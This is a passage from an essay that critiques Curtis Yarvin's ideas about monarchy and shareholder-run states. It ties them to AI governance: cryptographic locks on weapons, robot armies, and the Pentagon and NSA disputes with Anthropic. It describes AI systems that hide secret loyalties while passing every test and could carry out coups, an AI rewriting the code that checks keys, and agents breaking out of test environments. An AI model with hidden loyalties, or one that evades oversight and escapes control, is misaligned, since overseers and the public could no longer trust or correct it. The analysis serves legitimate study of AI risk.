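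That is a better argument than the one about tone, because a user can persuade Claude to change its tone, as Yarvin did, but can't persuade it to reopen a closed account. Still, one case doesn't establish a pattern, and a company may turn a customer away for nonpolitical reasons. To establish discrimination, Kendal would need to show that comparable groups on the left kept their access. Published reasons for refusals and a right of appeal would make that comparison much easier without weakening any barrier against weapons.

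The lawyer Preston Byrne extends the worry to work on controlling AI systems, which Yarvin's own writing doesn't do. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026) attacks a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Byrne replies that the Constitution protects speech but not accounting fraud, and that American law generally protects writing software as a form of expression.

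Byrne's main precedent is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising industry group that dealt with "digital safety" until it disbanded in 2024. According to the House Judiciary Committee, whose account Byrne follows, the group worked with regulators to pressure Twitter into silencing Donald Trump and organised boycotts when the platform resisted. Byrne expects evaluators inside AI companies to behave the same way.

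The comparison is weaker than he suggests. The advertising group existed to decide which speech was fit to appear beside advertisements. Amodei wants his evaluators to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned. An evaluator can't tell an agent's views on political questions such as immigration from the fact that it broke out of its test environment.

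Byrne's argument is stronger on what such an office might become. Evaluators with access to a company's training process could check its models' political answers as easily as its security, and a future government might ask them to. "Alignment" could also be interpreted to include political conformity, since a model that declines to repeat official doctrine is, in a sense, not doing what somebody intended. A written rule barring evaluators from assessing political opinions would address much of this concern, but it would not entirely satisfy Byrne, because he thinks the state is probably the worst possible custodian of such technology.

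## The political order as the greater danger, and monarchy as the remedy

Yarvin begins *Do not punch rationalists* by claiming that "the largest existential risk facing humanity is the present global political order," which he thinks people should fear instead of AI. He calls this order an oligarchy and says the most effective thing an altruist can do is replace it with a monarchy.

He doesn't say how the political order would destroy humanity. The closest he comes is a scene at the end of the essay, in which clever people in San Francisco dodge tents and apparent corpses on the way to their trains. That is misgovernment, but cities have recovered from much worse. He could have argued that governments would be responsible for a nuclear war that ended civilisation, since they own the weapons. But monarchs start wars too, and in the summer of 1914 three emperors took their countries into a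 world war within about a week.

The word "global" may matter more. In *Patchwork*, a 2008 series reprinted by Cave Complex in *Patchwork, A Reader*, Yarvin wrote that civilisation has flourished when it was most divided politically, as in ancient Greece, medieval Italy and Europe before 1914. If one order covers the whole world, nobody can flee to a better-run neighbour or copy it, so a bad order might last forever. That would be an existential risk in the usual sense. This reading is an inference from the older series, though, and the idea of a single global order is hard to reconcile with the separate governments in Washington and Beijing.

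In the 2026 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Peter McCormack asks Yarvin whether the AI boom, with companies far ahead of governments, is the moment when people realise that democracy doesn't work. Yarvin talks mostly about finance, but he says that if our systems worked well, they wouldn't constantly need new technology to bail them out. He thinks Edwardian technology should be enough for a London as nice as the Edwardian one. This argument, that AI props up a failing government by making life more comfortable, is very different from the fear that AI will give a bad government an obedient army.

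### The proof that altruists should be monarchists

Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, where money and effort do the most good. Many work on AI risk or pay for others to do so. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, Yarvin offers them a better mission and a proof that "the only effective altruism is monarchism". He argues that the government is potentially the most effective organisation in any civilisation, and that all effective large organisations are monarchies, in the sense that one person commands them. He concludes that an effective altruist should try to establish an altruistic monarchy.

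Yarvin gives two reasons for his claim about government, that it has the most resources and a monopoly of force. One of his readers changed "effective" to "destructive" in the sentence and kept both reasons, and it was just as convincing. The claim also gives an altruist little guidance on what to do. Someone with a thousand dollars to donate needs to know what another thousand dollars will achieve. We know roughly what it costs to save a life with mosquito nets, but nobody knows what it costs to make a good king slightly more likely.

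Yarvin's examples of effective monarchies are armies, films, restaurants and corporations. More recently he has invited people to compare a laptop from Apple with one from an imaginary California Department of Computing, and said that almost any Fortune 500 chief executive would govern better than Washington does. He also likes to point out that every ship has a captain. But an inquiry on shore can take away a captain's licence if he runs the ship aground. The head of Apple answers to a board and to the courts, and his customers can buy another company's laptop.

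Alexander makes a deeper objection in Astral Codex Ten. A company can manage without separated powers because a state enforces its rules. If the chief executive kept all the profits, the shareholders would sue, and the police would eventually enforce the judgment. But a president commands the police, and checks and balances exist to deal with that problem. Companies never have to solve it, so their success without checks and balances is no evidence that a country could do the same.

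Even if every effective organisation were a monarchy, Yarvin's proof would not show that monarchs are kind. The same premises would also give a conqueror reason to set up a monarchy. An altruist choosing between a muddled government and an effective one has to know what the effective one would try to do. Yarvin deals with this by changing the adjective, calling the goal an altruistic monarchy and then, in the same sentence, "an accountable monarchy". But an accountable monarch need not be altruistic, because the people he answers to may want harm done.

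Gray Mirror's *Monarchism and fascism today* gives a fuller definition. Yarvin wants an absolute yet accountable monarch, or "sovereign CEO", who governs by the Latin maxim that the health of the people is the supreme law. Many tyrants could have endorsed that maxim, so the monarch's accountability depends on who judges whether he has followed it and what they can do if he hasn't.

### A country with shareholders

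Yarvin's most detailed answer is neocameralism, a design he developed on his first blog for running a state as a joint-stock company. He imagines California under a chief executive called Steve. A group of controllers has the only job of judging whether Steve is managing responsibly and replacing him if he isn't. But if the controllers disagree about what "responsible" means, they will form factions and threaten to dismiss Steve unless he does them favours, and California will have a parliament again.

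So Yarvin defines responsibility as profit. In his scheme, shareholders own the country, choose the chief executive and collect the dividends, but make no management decisions. Anomaly UK's *checked power* (2016), a sympathetic post, explains why he wants many owners. A single owner can run the country for any purpose, but the private aims of a large and varied group more or less cancel out, leaving the shared wish for a return on the investment. On this reading, having many shareholders concentrates power instead of dividing it, because together they amount to one abstract owner who wants only that return.

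The residents have much less. In *Patchwork* they sign a contract with the state but cannot enforce it, because Yarvin thinks "no sovereign can be subject to law." Their protection is that they can leave. The company makes its money from the value of its land, and land is worth more where people are safe and the courts are fair. Yarvin compares North and South Korea to argue that a company that locked its residents in would ruin its own property.

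This works for residents who bring in money. Yarvin admits that some people in San Francisco would cost the company more than they earned it, and that no other state would want them either. In the next instalment he joked about turning them into biodiesel, then proposed sealing each one in a cell with a virtual-reality headset. Readers are not supposed to take him entirely literally, but the problem is real, and AI could make it much worse. If machines did most of the paid work, most residents might cost more than they brought in, and a company run only for profit would have no reason to keep them.

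Giving residents shares could help, since a resident who receives dividends is worth having. In the comments on an Econlib blog post (2009), a reader, Devin Finbarr, suggested giving 30 percent of the shares to soldiers and their families, 30 percent to citizens and 20 percent to charities, universities and the like. Yarvin said he would start with something similar. But he wanted the shares to become tradable after a few years, and people who sold theirs would again have no dividends.

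### Locks on the weapons

The shareholders also have to be able to dismiss a chief executive who has an army. In *Patchwork*, Yarvin proposed to do this with cryptography. The shareholders jointly hold the master keys to the state. They delegate authority to a board and a chief executive, who delegate it down through the officers to the weapons, which won't fire without a valid code. If the chief executive refuses to go, the shareholders authorise somebody else, and the guns of the dismissed executive's loyalists stop working. Another of Yarvin's posts, which Alexander quotes, extends the locks from nuclear weapons "right down to small arms".

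Yarvin suggests secret sharing as a way for a group to hold a key jointly. The cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented the technique independently in 1979. In a simple version of Shamir's method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each shareholder gets one point on the line. One point alone is useless, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Any two shareholders can draw the line and read off the key. The designer can require three people by using a parabola, or *t* people by using a polynomial of degree *t* − 1.

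The idea has a precedent in the code locks that the United States has had on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. But a nuclear arsenal is small and closely guarded, and Finbarr thought a whole army would find ways round the locks. It could buy unlocked weapons, develop new ones, or provoke a war, get everything unlocked and then turn on the owners. He also asked who would control the software that connected the locks to the shares. Unqualified Reservations' *Ends and odds* (2009) sent readers to this exchange, and it contains Yarvin's best defence of the scheme.

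Yarvin told Finbarr that "in the 21st century, technology obviates loyalty." But when Finbarr pressed him about smuggled weapons, he appealed to people's incentives instead. Such a plot would need hundreds or thousands of participants, he argued, and the first to inform on the others would gain more than any of the plotters, so almost nobody would dare to suggest one. This is a good reply, because real coups do fail when somebody talks.

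It stops working if the soldiers are machines, because nobody in the ranks would be left to inform on the chief executive. The publisher's blurb for *Patchwork* on the Moldbug archive site promises "invincible robot armies". A chief executive with such an army wouldn't need thousands of conspirators, only the few engineers who maintain the code that checks the keys, or an AI system able to rewrite that code.

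The best reply available to Yarvin is that an army that never refuses an order would also obey an order to arrest its old commander, as long as the shareholders' key overrides his. Human soldiers are less reliable, since they may side with the king against the board. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board with a master key and a workforce of machines would have got its way. But the shareholders' control would then depend on a check inside equipment that the ruler's own people install and repair, and that shareholders living abroad cannot inspect.

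Yarvin also argues that a ruler with nothing to fear has no reason to be cruel. In his account, Stalin had to kill because any of the old Bolsheviks could have replaced him, whereas a king with a clear successor can relax. The argument has some merit, but King Leopold II of Belgium counts against it. From 1885 he held the Congo as his private property, ran it for profit and had no rival there, and his agents' demand for rubber led to an enormous number of deaths. Journalists and missionaries exposed him, and the Belgian parliament took the colony away in 1908. Yarvin could answer that Leopold was the sole owner and that the Congolese had no way to leave. But if a ruler has nothing to fear from anyone, his shareholders cannot hold him accountable, so this argument undermines Yarvin's claim that they would.

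Anomaly UK says shareholder control of a sovereign company "absolutely requires" the weapon locks, doubts that they are practical, and therefore prefers an ordinary royal family. This is more consistent than wanting the sovereign CEO now and the locks later. Yarvin told Finbarr that cryptography can preserve a stable regime but cannot create one.

### People who can refuse

Others who have considered the same problem, a ruler whose forces never refuse orders, conclude that power should be divided. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, officers of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader who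 had replaced such officers with AI systems loyal to him would not have needed their cooperation.

The report describes two other routes. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, so that military robots passed every test and later carried out a coup for him. Or a few officials could keep the strongest models to themselves and use their advantage in planning, weapons design and hacking until nobody could resist them. The report recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup and have outsiders search the models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy critical systems from several suppliers.

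Jordan Fisher makes a similar argument about government in general, that automation removes people who can refuse orders. A law against some abuse works partly because clerks and policemen would have to carry out the abuse, and some would refuse. Yarvin regards this friction as the problem, because an official who can refuse an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful one. But how much harm comes from removing such officials depends on the ruler, and neither the proof nor the maxim about the health of the people guarantees a good one.

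People can worry about both the rulers who control AI and the AI itself. Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) treats AI systems that act against human wishes and people who use AI to seize power as separate dangers, and takes both seriously. Work on the two also overlaps, since an auditor checking whether a model is secretly loyal to the head of a company needs much the same tools as one looking for a goal the model picked up by accident.

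The two fears conflict on one point, because people who fear dictators want a model that can refuse its commander, while people who fear the model want it to accept correction. A model could do both if it refused to take part in a coup but never resisted being switched off. Whoever wrote the list of orders it should refuse would still have considerable power, which is a reason to want several companies to write their own lists.

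### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named the company a supply-chain risk, a label the US government had normally reserved for firms with links to foreign adversaries. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and the first courts to consider the matter disagreed about whether to suspend the label.

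The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Gruber (2026) quotes, thought the government's reaction was predictable. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson writes that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company, because such weapons determine what a country is free to do. America can bomb Iran, for example, but not nuclear-armed North Korea. Thompson's argument is close to Yarvin's view that somebody must be supreme. It is persuasive as a prediction about states, but it leaves open whether the company was right to refuse.

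Nobody was clearly supreme in the dispute. The government could punish Anthropic but couldn't make it drop its exceptions. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon had another supplier almost at once, so one company's refusal protects the public only if its competitors refuse too. Anthropic quite possibly got its scruples from the universities and the press, as a defender of Yarvin might say, but in that case the Cathedral persuaded one supplier and failed to bind either the Pentagon or the next supplier.

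The government easily won the next dispute. According to Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception*, the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived in a one-page letter from the Commerce Secretary at 5:21 on Friday evening, 12 June, without a hearing or a court order. Anthropic had complied by midnight. The security blog flyingpenguin points out that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone, and concludes that the government's real purpose was to punish a company it had been fighting all year. The difference in treatment is suspicious but doesn't prove the motive. Whatever the motive, the controls needed only one official's signature, which is roughly how a sovereign CEO would govern all the time.

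### A request from the NSA

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

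In this case the state made a request about discoveries the companies had told it about, and the companies seem to have partly complied. They might have been less free to comply only in part if the agency had sent an order, as the Commerce Department did in June. Academics could only give opinions. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure and opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

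The episode also casts doubt on Yarvin's weapon locks. Shamir's method is safe from any amount of computing power, since a single point on a line contains no information about where the line crosses the axis. But a rifle also has to check that an order comes from the right person, and the digital signatures commonly used for this rely on mathematical problems that are very hard, but not impossible, to solve. AI systems are getting better at such problems, and a chief executive who wanted to keep his job would have a strong reason to use the best of them to try to break his shareholders' locks.
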